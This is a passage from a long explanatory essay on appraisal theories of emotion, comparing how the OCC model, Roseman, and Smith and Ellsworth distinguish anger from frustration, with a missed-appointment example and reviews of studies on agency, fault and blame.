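People often don't become angry even when they make several of the appraisals associated with anger. Roseman cites a study by Tong (2010) in which the probability of anger was 0.21 when people appraised an event as unfair, 0.33 when they also found it unpleasant, and 0.39 when they held other people responsible as well. Adding an appraisal of obstacles did not raise the probability further. Roseman suggests that control potential may be the missing appraisal. This is possible, but these figures can't show that it is the missing appraisal.

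### A bad effect or a bad quality

The later versions add another condition for both frustration and anger. The 1996 version distinguished between problems that come from the character of a person or thing and problems that do not. By 2018, this distinction had become "problem type". A problem is instrumental if an event is unwanted because of its effects, such as blocking a goal, and intrinsic if the event is unwanted because of an inherent quality.

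Problem type separates frustration from disgust. A tin that will not open is frustrating because it keeps someone from their dinner. If it opens but the food has rotted, the food itself is the problem, and the person is disgusted. When another person is the cause, the same distinction separates anger from contempt. A manager may be angry with an employee because his late report held up a project, or have contempt for him because she thinks he is incompetent.

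In *Rejecting the Unworthy*, Roseman (2018) again explains this by what the emotions do. Frustration, anger and guilt are "attack" emotions, which push against an obstacle, another person or oneself, respectively, to change what is happening. Disgust, contempt and shame are "rejection" emotions, which push something away. People can often change what they do but find it harder to change what they are like. Anger might therefore get the manager the next report on time, whereas contempt would lead her to keep the employee off the project.

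An action can lead to either anger or contempt, because people infer qualities from actions. If the manager takes the late report as a sign of incompetence, she may move from anger to contempt. Roseman calls the support for problem type partial. One study found that controllability, rather than problem type, separated guilt from shame. He and his co-authors also found no sign that people see the cause of disgust as more lasting than the cause of frustration, even though an inherent quality might seem more permanent than a blocked goal. In their most recent data, the judgement that something or someone was "beneath some standard" best captured the rejection emotions.

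That wording complicates the comparison with the OCC model, where judging an action against a standard is part of anger. In Roseman's model, judging that a person is beneath a standard suggests contempt. Both theories can be right if anger involves judging the action and contempt involves judging the person.

The table shows what has changed between the versions. Frustration always requires circumstances, or no specified cause, where anger requires another person.

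| Version | What frustration and anger both require, besides a motive-inconsistent event | Counterpart when people caused the event themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | They deserved a positive outcome | Regret |
| 1984 | They see themselves as strong | Regret |
| 2018 | They can do something about it, and the problem is instrumental | Guilt |

In Roseman's 1984 model, people who had caused a bad event felt guilt if they were weak and regret if they were strong. His 2018 model reverses this, linking regret to low control potential and guilt to high, because he now sees guilt as a way of pushing oneself to behave differently or make amends.

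### The missed appointment in Roseman's terms

The table below classifies the five versions of the missed appointment. It assumes the traveller thinks they deserved to get there, which the 1979 grid requires for frustration and anger.

| Why the traveller missed the appointment | Original grid (1979) | With the 1990 revision |
|---|---|---|
| A tree fell on the line | Frustration | Frustration |
| The driver overslept | Anger | Anger if the traveller focuses on the driver, frustration if on the appointment |
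| The driver stopped to help an injured passenger | Anger | Anger if the traveller focuses on the driver, frustration if on the appointment |
| The traveller misread the timetable | Regret | Regret or guilt if the traveller focuses on the mistake, frustration if on the appointment |
| Nobody knows why the train did not come | No clear place | Frustration |

The original grid has no clear place for the unexplained absence. It allows only circumstances, another person or oneself as the cause, and a traveller who has no idea what happened has not attributed the absence to any of these. The 1990 revision covers this case because it allows frustration without a specified cause. If the traveller assumes that someone at the railway made a mistake, the emotion becomes anger, as in the OCC model.

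Control potential could change several of these results. The traveller had no other way of getting to the appointment. If it also can't be rearranged, the 2018 version predicts sadness in the case of the tree and dislike of the driver who overslept. A traveller who can get another appointment that afternoon is more likely to be frustrated or angry. This is surprising, since many people would expect to be angrier with the driver if the loss were permanent. Roseman could reply that a traveller who can't rearrange the appointment still hopes for an apology or compensation, and so has some control.

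Unlike the OCC model, the grid classifies the two drivers the same way in both columns. But it does not specify which of several causes a traveller will pick. One driver stopped because a passenger was hurt. A traveller who sees the injury as the cause would attribute the delay to circumstances and be frustrated, while one who sees the driver's decision as the cause would be angry. People may well be more likely to overlook a driver's decision when they approve of it. If so, a judgement of blame would affect the emotion by influencing what they see as the cause.

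## Smith and Ellsworth: anger marked by human agency, frustration by attention

In their 1985 study, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth worked from people's ratings of remembered events instead of a grid. Like Roseman, they found that anger goes with seeing another person as the cause. Frustration fit Roseman's model less well. It was distinguished by how closely people attended to the situation, while sadness was the emotion that went with impersonal circumstances.

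### Emotions as positions on six dimensions

In a dimensional theory, appraisals are matters of degree. A commuter might think a bus driver was mostly responsible for a delay and heavy traffic was partly responsible. Ratings on several scales locate an event, much as latitude and longitude locate a town, and events that evoke the same emotion tend to lie in the same region. These regions can overlap, so a set of ratings makes some emotions more likely than others but doesn't determine which one a person feels.

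The 1985 study covered 15 emotions. People recalled a time when they felt one of them and rated how they appraised the situation. Smith and Ellsworth had proposed eight dimensions: pleasantness, anticipated effort, attention, certainty, responsibility, control, legitimacy and perceived obstacle. They then used principal component analysis, which combines questions whose answers rise and fall together.

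This left six dimensions. Pleasantness, effort, attention and certainty came out as expected, while the questions about responsibility and control formed two new dimensions:

- **Human agency** is whether the person or someone else was responsible for the situation or in control of it.
- **Situational control** is whether any human being controlled the situation or impersonal circumstances did.

Both dimensions are needed to distinguish the three causes in Roseman's grid. A burglary and a kitchen fire that the victim started by accident are both at the human end of situational control, but at opposite ends of human agency. A flood is at the circumstances end of situational control.

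*Appraisal Theories for Emotion Classification in Text* (Hofmann, Troiano and colleagues, 2020) reprints the 1985 positions of seven emotions, three of which appear below. Zero is the average for all the events people recalled.

| Dimension, and what a positive number means | Anger | Sadness | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness: more unpleasant | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Human agency: oneself rather than someone else | −0.94 | −0.36 | 1.31 |
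| Certainty: more uncertain | −0.29 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Attention: more attention | 0.12 | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Effort: more effort | 0.53 | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Situational control: circumstances rather than people | −0.96 | 1.15 | −0.29 |

Anger and sadness were almost equally unpleasant but differed most on situational control, where the gap of 2.11 is about three times as large as on any other dimension. In Smith and Ellsworth's sense of the term, anger's low score means that angry people thought a human being was in control. The term is easy to misread, and Hofmann and colleagues describe it as the ability to cope, which would make the low score mean that angry people feel unable to cope.

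Frustration is not one of the seven emotions. Ellsworth and Smith report that high attention distinguished frustration from the other unpleasant emotions, whereas attention was particularly low in boredom and disgust. Frustration may be close to anger on some other dimensions. *CAPE* (2024), which instructs a language model to predict emotions from six similar dimensions, lists both as involving high effort and little responsibility on the person's own part.

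Smith and Ellsworth asked whether people were trying to attend to the situation or to think about something else, whereas Roseman's 1990 revision distinguishes focusing on the event from focusing on its cause. A woman who spends an hour trying to fix a printer is attending closely to the situation, whether she is thinking about the paper jam or about the colleague who caused it. The 1985 result therefore neither supports nor undermines Roseman's proposal.

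### Anger before and after an exam

In their 1985 study, Smith and Ellsworth asked participants to recall experiences of single emotions, but people often feel several at once. So in 1987 they studied students just before a midterm exam and again when they received their grades. Most students reported two or more emotions at once, especially before the exam.

In the memories studied in 1985, anger was associated with unpleasantness, other-agency (seeing someone else as responsible), effort and moderate certainty. In the exam study, it was associated only with unpleasantness and other-agency. Smith and Ellsworth concluded that some appraisals are central to an emotion while others only accompany typical cases. For example, a student may be angry with an examiner whether or not she expects to have to do anything about the grade.

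The exam study could not do the same for frustration, because few students felt it. Situational control did not emerge as a dimension either, presumably because none of the students were particularly sad.

### Starting from the appraisal

In their 1988 study, Ellsworth and Smith asked 240 Stanford undergraduates to recall an unpleasant experience that fitted one of ten appraisals, with about 24 students for each. Some recalled a time when they or someone else had been responsible for what was happening or in control of it. Others recalled a time when circumstances beyond anyone's control had determined events. The rest recalled an unfair event, a situation they were certain or uncertain about, or one they felt a need to attend to or put out of their minds.

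The experiences included wrecking a parent's car, breaking up with a partner and learning that a parent had cancer. The students first rated their appraisals on 11-point scales. They then rated from 1 to 9 how well each of 25 words described what they had felt at the time.

As predicted, students were angrier when they recalled someone else's agency (an average of 5.80) than when they recalled their own (4.51). Guilt showed the opposite pattern, averaging 2.97 for someone else's agency and 5.00 for their own. Anger was almost the same whether the other person had been responsible for the situation (5.76) or in control of it (5.83).

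Ellsworth and Smith expected students to be less angry about events beyond anyone's control than about events with a human agent, but average anger was 4.96 and 5.15, too close to count as a difference. Only sadness differed as predicted, averaging 6.91 for events beyond anyone's control and 5.50 for the others.

The anger comparison is weaker counterevidence than it appears, because the 5.15 combines events that students attributed to other people with events they attributed to themselves. Events beyond anyone's control produced 0.84 points less anger than events attributed to other people. This comparison is more relevant to distinguishing anger from frustration, but Ellsworth and Smith did not report a test of it.

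They offered another explanation. The events beyond anyone's control were also more unpleasant, involved bigger obstacles and scored higher on other-agency than the events with a human agent. After they adjusted for differences on the other appraisals, the expected gap in anger appeared, with averages of 4.49 and 5.39. This adjustment estimates how angry the groups would have been if they had rated their events the same on those appraisals.

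After the same adjustment, the averages for sadness were 6.19 and 5.52, which no longer differed reliably. If the adjusted figures are evidence that circumstances make people less angry, they are also evidence that circumstances themselves may not make people sadder. Ellsworth and Smith suggested that sadness may depend on finding a situation uncontrollable, which often goes along with attributing it to circumstances.

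The ratings of all 240 students support the theory more clearly. Anger correlated at 0.43 with other-agency and at −0.27 with situational control, so students tended to be less angry the more they thought circumstances had determined events. Both correlations are moderate, and many students did not fit the pattern.

### "Frustrated" as a word for anger, and "something" as an agent

Two features of the questionnaires make the 1988 results hard to use for distinguishing frustration from anger.

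First, the anger score included frustration. Ellsworth and Smith had meant to measure anger, disgust and frustration separately, and the three had been distinct in 1985. But students who rated one highly now tended to rate the others highly too, so the researchers averaged the ratings of six words into a single anger score: "angry", "scornful", "contemptuous", "resentful", "disgusted" and "frustrated".

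If a student changed her rating of "frustrated" from 1 to 9, her anger score would rise by 1.3 points, more than the 0.84-point difference between events attributed to other people and events beyond anyone's control. If a cancelled flight makes people frustrated but not angry, their frustration would still raise their anger scores and make the two kinds of event look more alike than they are.

The ratings could have gone together because anger includes frustration, as on the hierarchical reading of the OCC model, or because frustration and anger are separate emotions that people often have at the same time. Mixed emotions were common. Only 15 of the 240 students reported just one emotion at or above the midpoint of the scale, and the average student reported almost four.

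The second problem is that the other-agency score could be high when there was no other agent. One question asked how responsible "someone or something other than yourself" was for bringing about the events, and "something" could include a disease or a storm. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reuses the 1985 questions and has the same wording, so this ambiguity probably affected the earlier study too.

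The other questions in the score made this worse. Suppose a student's father has cancer. She would probably answer that she was not responsible, that something other than herself was, that she could not influence what was happening and that it was unfair. Each of these answers moves her score towards other-agency. Of the six questions in the score, only the one about whether some*one* else was controlling events would clearly move it the other way.

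This may be why events beyond anyone's control scored 8.01 on other-agency, almost as high as the 8.28 for events students chose because someone else was responsible or in control. Some students may also have seen a person behind an event they called uncontrollable, such as a drunk driver behind a fatal accident. We can't separate these explanations using the combined score. The adjusted anger figures have the same problem, since Ellsworth and Smith adjusted for a measure of other people's agency that also reflected the role of diseases and storms.

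### Frustration when people want to look away

The 1988 study also tested the link between frustration and attention, using the 46 students who had recalled needing either to pay close attention or to put something out of their minds. For this comparison, Ellsworth and Smith analysed the word "frustrated" separately. They expected more frustration among the students who wanted to pay attention, but it averaged 5.13 in that group and 7.50 among those who wanted to shut the event out.

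These figures also suggest that "frustrated" did not mean the same thing as "angry" to the students. Those who wanted to shut the event out had an average anger score of 4.90. Since "frustrated" averaged 7.50, the other five words in the score (angry, scornful, contemptuous, resentful and disgusted) must have averaged about 4.4, although "angry" on its own may have been rated higher than the other four.

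The size of the obstacle may explain the result better than attention does. Students who wanted to shut the event out also reported bigger obstacles to their goals, averaging 8.44 against 7.07. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it fits the common idea that bigger obstacles are more frustrating.

The kind of event people recalled may also have mattered. People asked to remember a frustrating experience may think of problems they were busy trying to solve. For the 1988 study, researchers asked students about unpleasant experiences in general, and the students described very important ones, including their parents' divorces and the deaths of friends. Someone can be intensely frustrated by a divorce they can't prevent and still not want to think about it.

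Ellsworth and Smith suggest that unpleasant situations often give people reasons both to pay attention and to turn away. A man whose computer has lost his essay may want to forget it, but he has to keep looking at the screen to get it back. They regard the role of attention in frustration as an open question. Because the two results conflict, high attention is not a reliable sign of frustration.

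### Later ratings of the two emotions

More recent work confirms that frustration is hard to place on these dimensions. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, researchers gave people in the United States short scenarios that each named an emotion to imagine feeling, then asked them the questions from 1985. The study covered the same 15 emotions and kept the ratings of 41 participants. The researchers then used a statistical classifier to predict from the ratings which emotion each scenario was about.

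Anger was among the easiest emotions to identify and frustration among the hardest, and their ratings overlapped. This could happen if anger has a distinctive appraisal pattern while frustration occurs with many patterns, including anger's. Roseman and colleagues reached a similar view when they allowed frustration to have any cause.

Agency did little to separate people's emotions in this study. Emotions that the theory assigns to different agents were on average only 1.06 times as far apart as emotions it assigns to the same agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison covers all 15 emotions, so agency may still separate anger from frustration. Language models answering the same questions separated emotions by agency more clearly than people did, with ratios between 1.11 and 1.19.

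*Cognitive Appraisals Affect Both Embodiment of Thermal Sensation and Its Mapping*, a study of people's reactions to temperature, avoids one of the problems with the 1988 study by keeping "frustrated" and "angry" apart. It compares reports of anger or dislike with reports of frustration, resignation, indifference or anxiety. People tended to report anger or dislike when they held another person responsible for how hot or cold they were, which supports the link between anger and other-agency. However, we can learn little about frustration from these results because the researchers grouped it with three other feelings.

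### Why anger might need someone to be angry with

Ellsworth and Smith explain the link between anger and human agents by anger's function, much as Roseman later did. Following earlier writers such as Walter Cannon and Carroll Izard, they take that function to be preparing a person to attack and remove an obstacle, which can work if the obstacle is a human being but not if it is something like a storm.

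The idea that anger serves to remove an obstacle by putting pressure on someone fits two of Smith and Ellsworth's findings. Anger went with both obstacles and other-agency, and people felt guilty rather than angry about what they had done themselves, when they had nobody else to pressure.

Other results fit less well with the idea that people become angry because they think they can influence someone. Resignation was nearly the same when someone else was in control (an average of 4.32) as when circumstances were (4.39), though the idea implies it should be lower when another person is in control. Students were also more resigned about events they attributed to other people than about events they attributed to themselves.

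The other-agency score doesn't fit the explanation well. One of its six questions asked students how far they could influence what was happening, and the less influence they reported, the higher their score. Higher scores went with more anger. The wording may be the problem, as it may have been with Roseman's questions about power, because the question asked about influence over events rather than over the person responsible. A tenant, for example, can't undo an eviction notice but may be able to shame her landlord into withdrawing it.

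Having a human cause is also different from having a target that anger can influence. A driver has no way to influence a motorist who cuts in and speeds away, but thumping a vending machine sometimes releases the chocolate. *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior*, a study of anger, gives computer trouble as an everyday example of losing control for external reasons, and people in this position may have nobody to pressure.

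To test the functional argument properly, researchers would have to vary separately whether the cause is human and whether anger could change anything. If the argument is right about what people respond to, the vanished motorist should provoke less anger than one stuck at the next red light, whereas both should provoke the same amount if people respond only to whether the cause is human. The 1988 study did not make this comparison.

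If anger evolved because it was useful on average, it can still occur where it is useless, and Ellsworth and Smith accept that emotions are not always adaptive. On this reading, the argument explains why anger *usually* has a human target but does not rule out anger without one. It also gives no reason to restrict anger to people who are at fault, since shouting may move an innocent person out of the way as effectively as a guilty one.

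### Where the missed appointment falls

The table places the five versions of the missed appointment on the two agency dimensions and lists the emotions that are more likely in each, based on the findings. These are tendencies, so a traveller could feel several of the emotions at once.

| Why the traveller missed the appointment | Human agency | Situational control | More likely emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
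| A tree fell on the line | Not oneself | Circumstances | Sadness |
| The driver overslept | Someone else | Human | Anger, perhaps contempt |
| The driver stopped to help an injured passenger | Someone else | Human, or partly circumstances | Anger, but less if the injury seems to have decided matters |
| The traveller misread the timetable | Oneself | Human | Guilt or shame |
| Nobody knows why the train did not come | Unclear | Unclear | Perhaps fear, because of the uncertainty |

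Contempt appears beside anger, and shame beside guilt, because the emotions in each pair had very similar appraisals in 1985. Fear is a weak prediction in the last case. It was associated with uncertainty in 1985, but in 1988 students who recalled being uncertain were not reliably more afraid than those who recalled being certain. The traveller may also have little left to fear once the appointment is over.

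The two drivers differ less in Smith and Ellsworth's account than in the OCC model, because neither agency dimension requires the traveller to think the driver did wrong. But the driver who stopped to help would probably get a lower other-agency score on the 1988 questionnaire, because it included questions about fairness. A traveller who thought the delay was fair would give a lower score even while agreeing that the driver had caused it.

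Frustration is missing from the table because the agency dimensions do not determine it. It could occur in any of the five versions, depending on how the traveller attends to the situation. One traveller might keep checking the departure board and ringing the office to rearrange the appointment, while another opens a novel and tries to forget the morning. The first is more likely to be frustrated according to the 1985 study, but the second is according to the 1988 study.

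## Does anger require fault, or only that someone else caused the blockage?

The three theories disagree most clearly about a person who blocks someone's goal without doing anything wrong. In the OCC model, the traveller can't be angry with the driver who stopped to help without thinking that he should have driven on. In Roseman's 2018 model, it is enough that the driver caused the missed appointment, as long as the traveller thinks something can still be done about it. In Smith and Ellsworth's studies, judgements of cause, control and fairness tended to occur together, so the findings don't show which of the three matters for anger.

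Whether anger requires fault affects the scope of frustration too. If it does, people who blamelessly get in our way can frustrate us but not anger us. If anger requires only that another person caused the blockage, frustration is mostly limited to obstacles like jammed locks and fallen trees.

### A helpful driver, a correct referee and a careless friend

A traveller who missed a job interview because the driver stopped to help someone might still snap at the driver. Roseman could call this anger, but Ortony and colleagues would have to call it distress unless the traveller blamed the driver.

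Footballers who shout at referees usually think the decision was wrong, so they blame the referee, as the OCC model requires for anger. A striker who knows he was offside when the referee disallows his goal is a better test. In the OCC model, he is distressed but not angry. In Roseman's 1979 version, he would dislike the referee instead of being angry, because he did not deserve the goal. The 2018 version does not require him to deserve it, so he could be angry if he thinks protesting might work. He might also see his own early run as the cause, which would rule out anger at the referee in any version. Smith and Ellsworth's findings don't clearly predict whether he would be angry, because the referee controlled the outcome but the outcome was fair.

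Suppose a friend offers to deliver your job application, stops at a café on the way and leaves the envelope there. He meant well, but he is still at fault, because he caused the loss by taking less care than he should have. All three theories allow you to be angry with him. If he had slipped on ice and dropped the envelope in a river, he would have caused the loss without being at fault, like the driver.

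People may not separate carelessness from its effects this neatly. *Predicting blame assignment in a case of negligent harm* (2010) tested whether blame depended on how much people thought someone had caused the harm, could have controlled it or could have foreseen it. Only ratings of causal impact predicted blame. If this holds more widely, people who blame the friend may be thinking mainly about how much he contributed to the loss, even though he is at fault because he was careless.

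### Harm and wrong

Some psychologists who study anger, resentment and indignation distinguish a harm from a wrong. A harm is any damage, including a blocked goal, whatever caused it. A wrong is a harm that someone is responsible for and cannot justify. People are responsible in this sense if they meant to cause the harm or could have foreseen and prevented it. The careless friend did both harm and wrong, while the driver and the referee did only harm, because they had good reasons for what they did.

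A wrong also frustrates a second goal, which is for other people to respect your rights. This explains why undoing the harm does not always end the bad feeling. If someone at the café finds the envelope and delivers it in time, you have lost nothing, but you may still resent your friend's carelessness.

On this view, people feel resentment at a wrong done to themselves or to someone they care about, and indignation at an injustice done to anyone. Anger is broader and requires only that people attribute a harm to some cause and focus on it. The OCC model's anger would then be closer to resentment, and Roseman's closer to anger in the broad sense. Ortony and colleagues could accept much of this, since they care about types of emotion rather than the words for them.

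Even after relabelling the emotions, we would still want to know whether people who lose something because of a blameless person feel and act like people who resent a wrong or like people whose lock has jammed. In the first case, it would make sense to group the driver who helped with the driver who overslept, and in the second, with the fallen tree.

Some evidence suggests that people can be angry about a harm they don't consider a wrong. In research James Averill published in 1983, 12% of respondents described being angry about an act they regarded as justified. This is a small minority, but even a few real cases would count against the claim that anger always requires fault. The development of anger in infants also suggests that it doesn't, since an infant can probably notice who took a toy away long before judging that the person had no right to take it.

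Craig Smith and Richard Lazarus's 1993 theory is harder to place because it links anger to holding someone else accountable, which can mean less than holding them fully responsible. The psychologist Fritz Heider had described several levels of responsibility. At the most basic level, people hold someone accountable for anything that person caused. The driver who helped is accountable at this level, but he is not to blame.

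Related work by Smith, Lazarus and two colleagues brings the theory closer to the OCC model. According to *Antecedents of Blame* (2023), this work suggests that blame comes between people's judgements about the cause and their anger. On this view, the traveller would have to conclude that the driver is to blame, not only that the driver made them late, before becoming angry.

### Unfair events in the 1988 study

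Ellsworth and Smith hoped to separate fairness from agency by asking one group of 24 students to recall a time when something unfair happened to them. Their anger averaged 6.47, the highest of the ten groups in the study. Anger averaged 5.80 among students who recalled someone else being responsible or in control, but with groups this small the difference was not reliable.

Fear did differ, averaging 3.21 for unfair events, compared with 5.42 when someone else was responsible and 5.00 when someone else was in control. If unfairness and other-agency were the same appraisal, these figures should have been similar. Ellsworth and Smith pointed to Roseman's 1984 proposal that being in the right makes people feel stronger, and therefore less afraid. Students asked about unfairness may also have thought of less threatening events, such as a bad grade rather than an accident.

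The students who recalled unfair events also had the highest other-agency score, 8.82, although nobody had asked them to recall an event that another person caused. But two of the six questions in that score were about fairness, so the result doesn't show that people think someone caused every injustice.

Answers to the two fairness questions correlated with answers to the four agency questions at 0.40 on average, nearly as strongly as the agency questions correlated with one another (0.41). The overlap was therefore not just a result of how the researchers calculated the score. But the correlations were moderate, so many students must have seen another person as the agent without finding the event very unfair, or the reverse. The study does not report how angry those students were, which would have been the most useful comparison.

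The results for guilt suggest that people can make finer distinctions about their own conduct than about other people's. Guilt averaged 5.82 when students recalled being responsible for an event and 4.17 when they recalled being in control of it. Ellsworth and Smith concluded that feeling blameworthy matters more for guilt than being able to influence events, and cited a 1987 study by McGraw that linked guilt more closely to self-blame than to seeing oneself as the cause. There was no such gap for anger. This may be because people know what they intended and could have done, but have to guess when judging others.

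### Which appraisals anger needs

In *The Appraisal Basis of Anger* (2003), Kuppens, Van Mechelen and colleagues tested whether appraisals are specific to anger, necessary for it, or sufficient for it. An appraisal is specific if it goes with anger and not with other negative emotions, necessary if anger never occurs without it, and sufficient if anger occurs whenever the appraisal does.

In their first study, 110 Belgian secondary school students each described three unpleasant situations. Some recalled situations in which a particular appraisal was present, such as "someone else was accountable", while others recalled situations in which it was absent. The second kind could show whether anger occurs without the appraisal. The students then rated how much fear, anger, shame and sadness they had felt.

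Two appraisals were specific to anger. One was that someone else was accountable. The other, which the researchers called arrogant entitlement, was that someone had claimed something they had no right to. Arrogant entitlement was more strongly linked to anger (regression coefficient 0.91) than accountability was (0.59). It was also the only instruction that clearly described another person doing wrong. This suggests that fault adds to anger, although the researchers did not report testing whether the two coefficients differed.

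The second study, of 100 university students, used more standard wording and asked about unfairness in general. Unfairness was again linked with anger, but also with sadness. The link with sadness makes sense if "unfair" can describe an undeserved loss, such as a crop flattened by hail, as well as a person's bad conduct. Accountability was still specific to anger.

To measure necessity, Kuppens and colleagues compared how common an appraisal was in angry situations with how common it was overall:

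**Necessity = (P(appraisal, given anger) − P(appraisal)) ÷ (1 − P(appraisal))**

The index is 1 if the appraisal is present in every case of anger, and 0 if it is no more common in situations that make people angry than in others. Suppose people hold someone else responsible in 50% of unpleasant situations and in 70% of those that make them angry. The index would be (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.4. A similar index measures sufficiency.

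All the values were well below 1, and in the first study they were generally no higher than 0.40. People had been angry without finding the situation unfair and without holding anyone else accountable, and they had also held someone accountable without being angry. For example, one student was embarrassed, not angry, when her best friend bullied their teammates.

Taken literally, these results count against the claims that anger requires fault and that it requires someone else to have caused the event, but there are two reasons to be cautious. In the main analysis of the second study, the researchers treated an appraisal as present only if the student rated it 2 or 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, so someone who found an event slightly unfair counted as not finding it unfair. Other cut-offs led to the same conclusion, however. The more serious problem is that the second study asked whether students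 considered someone else "responsible for what happened". A student could say yes because the person caused the event or because the person was at fault, so we can't tell from the answers which matters.

In the second study, every angry situation included at least one of the five measured components: an obstacle, someone else's responsibility, unfairness, control or a wish to express opposition. Kuppens and colleagues suggested that anger may require some of its typical components but no particular one. They also suggested that some people, but not others, may get angry only when someone else is accountable.

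In the first study, anger was linked with situations in which students "were frustrated", but in the second it had little or no link with the presence of obstacles. Kuppens and colleagues inferred that feeling frustrated matters more for anger than the blockage itself. But "frustrated" is itself an emotion word, so the result may show only that people use "frustrated" and "angry" for the same experiences.

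A later diary study of frustrating situations found four appraisals that were jointly sufficient for anger: being frustrated, someone else being present, the other person being accountable, and the other person having a hostile intention. When one or more was missing, anger was less common and less intense, and whether it occurred varied more, both between people and for the same person.

Hostile intent therefore seems to make anger more predictable without being required for it. Neither the careless friend nor the driver who helped has hostile intent, so we should expect reactions to them to vary from person to person. One traveller might shout at the driver, while another shrugs and goes home. We cannot use this finding to choose between the OCC model and Roseman's, because hostile intent is a stronger condition than fault.

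### Whether blame comes before anger or after it

Studies of remembered events can't settle whether anger requires fault, because blame may follow anger as well as produce it. Suppose a traveller is furious when the train does not come, and only later decides that the driver must have been careless. A questionnaire that evening would record both anger and blame, just as it would if the blame had come first.

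Researchers have a similar dispute about how people arrive at blame. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012), in *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, distinguish "blame-late" models, in which people work out what someone intended or knew before blaming them, from "blame-early" models, in which people blame first and make those inferences afterwards. If people often blame early, an angry person's belief that someone acted carelessly may be a justification for blame they had already assigned.

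Some experiments show that anger can increase blame. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock reported in 1999 that people who were already angry about something unrelated were more inclined than people in a neutral mood to blame a defendant. The defendant had not caused their anger, so the influence must have run from anger to blame. This does not rule out that blame also increases anger, and a 1996 study by Quigley and Tedeschi found that each increased the other.

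However, anger and blame do not always go together. *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports three studies in which participants judged someone who caused a harmful side effect and did not care about it. In the first, angrier participants blamed the person less, and the other two found no relationship between anger and blame. The paper describes this as perhaps its most surprising finding. The results fit poorly with both the idea that anger drives blame and the idea that people are angry to the extent that they blame someone.

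Ellsworth and Smith acknowledged in 1988 that nobody had clearly shown that appraisals cause emotions, and called for experiments or studies that follow people over time. The order of blame and emotion matters less in the OCC model, where a traveller who is upset at 9:00 and blames the driver at 9:05 becomes angry at 9:05. Roseman could say that the traveller was angry from the start, if the traveller already saw the driver as the cause.

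### Experiments that separate cause from fault

The best test would vary cause and fault independently and measure frustration and anger separately. The train example can cover all four combinations of cause and fault. In the table, the traveller can rearrange the appointment, so anger is possible under Roseman's 2018 model.

| What happened | Driver caused the loss | Driver at fault | OCC model | Roseman's 2018 model |
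|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tree closed the line | No | No | Distress | Frustration |
| The driver stopped to help a passenger | Yes | No | Distress | Anger |
| The driver overslept, but a tree had already closed the line | No | Yes | Distress, with separate reproach | Frustration |
| The driver overslept | Yes | Yes | Anger | Anger |

If travellers are no angrier with the driver who stops to help than they are about the tree, the OCC model is right to require fault. If they are as angry with him as with the driver who overslept, Roseman is right that causing the blockage is enough. An intermediate result would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that everyone is mildly angry, or that some travellers blame the driver and are very angry while the rest are not angry at all. Researchers would therefore have to look at individual answers as well as averages.

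They would also have to check that changing the cause had not changed the blame. In *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, people judged an agent more severely when the agent had directly caused an outcome than when something else had. The difference was 0.90 points, compared with 2.46 points between intentional and unintentional acts. Some travellers might blame the helpful driver a little just because he was the cause.

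Several experiments come close to this design. Russell and Giner-Sorolla (2011), in *Moral Anger, But Not Moral Disgust, Responds to Intentionality*, gave 241 people a story about a scientist who grows a steak from cloned cells. In some versions she knows what the cells are, and in others she believes they are beef because an assistant mislabelled them. She either eats the steak herself or serves it to a guest as beef, and the guest is upset to learn the truth.

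Russell and Giner-Sorolla found that people were angrier when the scientist knew what she was doing (anger rose from −0.25 to 0.29, on a scale where zero is the average) and also when she served the steak to a guest (from −0.21 to 0.26). The two effects seem to have been independent, which suggests that serving the guest made people angrier even when the scientist had made an honest mistake.

This is only weak support for anger without fault. Serving the steak to a guest violated his rights as well as upsetting him, so readers may have seen a wrong even in the honest mistake. A score of −0.25 is only below average, and could mean mild anger or none. People also thought the scientist had done more harm when she acted intentionally, although what happened to the guest was the same. Judgements of harm and intent can evidently influence each other even when an experimenter varies them separately.

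Landmann and Hess (2016), in *What elicits third-party anger?*, kept the cause the same and varied whether the person who caused the harm was at fault. In their first study, 138 visitors to a university open day in Berlin read a newspaper article about an elderly couple who invested in a fund on a bank assistant's recommendation. In one version, the assistant knew that the fund was very risky and received a bonus for selling it. In the other, even experts had not known about the risk. The couple either lost a lot of money or eventually got it all back.

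Readers' anger depended heavily on whether the assistant had behaved badly. The couple's loss had no significant effect on anger in this study or in a second test, and in a third it affected anger less than it affected compassion. Since the assistant recommended the fund in every version, the difference in anger must come from his conduct rather than his causal role. This supports the OCC model more than Roseman's.

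But these readers had lost nothing themselves. People reading about strangers may get angry only if someone did wrong, while people whose own goal is blocked may get angry even if no one did. Landmann and Hess cite two studies of competitive games, where the players' own results were at stake. In both, the effect of losing on anger depended on whether there had been cheating. This fits the OCC idea that anger combines a loss with a wrong, but players who lost fairly may still have felt some anger.

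*Antecedents of Blame*, an undergraduate thesis supervised by Craig Smith, comes closer to the ideal experiment. It used short scenarios that varied who caused an event, whether that person intended it, and whether they could foresee and control it, then measured blame and anger. The thesis concludes that judgements about these factors contribute to anger through blame. However, because blame and anger were measured together, the analysis can't fully rule out that anger increased the blame.

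More recent experiments mostly leave out either anger or variation in fault. *Which Matters More* varies intentions and outcomes, and *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* varies the intentions of two people who both contribute to an outcome, but both focus on blame or punishment rather than anger. *Moral anger, disgust, but also sadness* (Vives, Thébault Guiochon and colleagues, 2026) does include anger. Across two studies, 312 people read about acts such as one person tripping another, worded to emphasise either the victim or the perpetrator, and judged which emotions onlookers would show. They expected anger about equally with either wording. Every act was a wrong, so the result can't show whether people would expect anger without wrongdoing.

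The answer may also depend on which kind of anger researchers measure. *Moral outrage drives the interaction of harm and culpable intent* (2022) found that moral outrage responded to the combination of severe harm and culpable intent, but anger did not. We would expect this if "anger" broadly covers reactions to harm and "outrage" is closer to resentment or indignation. The OCC requirement of fault would then fit outrage better than much of what people call anger.

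The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz rejects both sides of this dispute. According to Penn State's textbook chapter, he argues that anger does not require a blocked goal, because unpleasant feelings alone can make anger more likely. If he is right, a toothache or a hot room could make someone angry with no one else involved, and neither fault nor another person's role in causing the blockage would reliably separate anger from frustration.

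## What counts as no one responsible: ignored agents, unknown causes, objects and oneself

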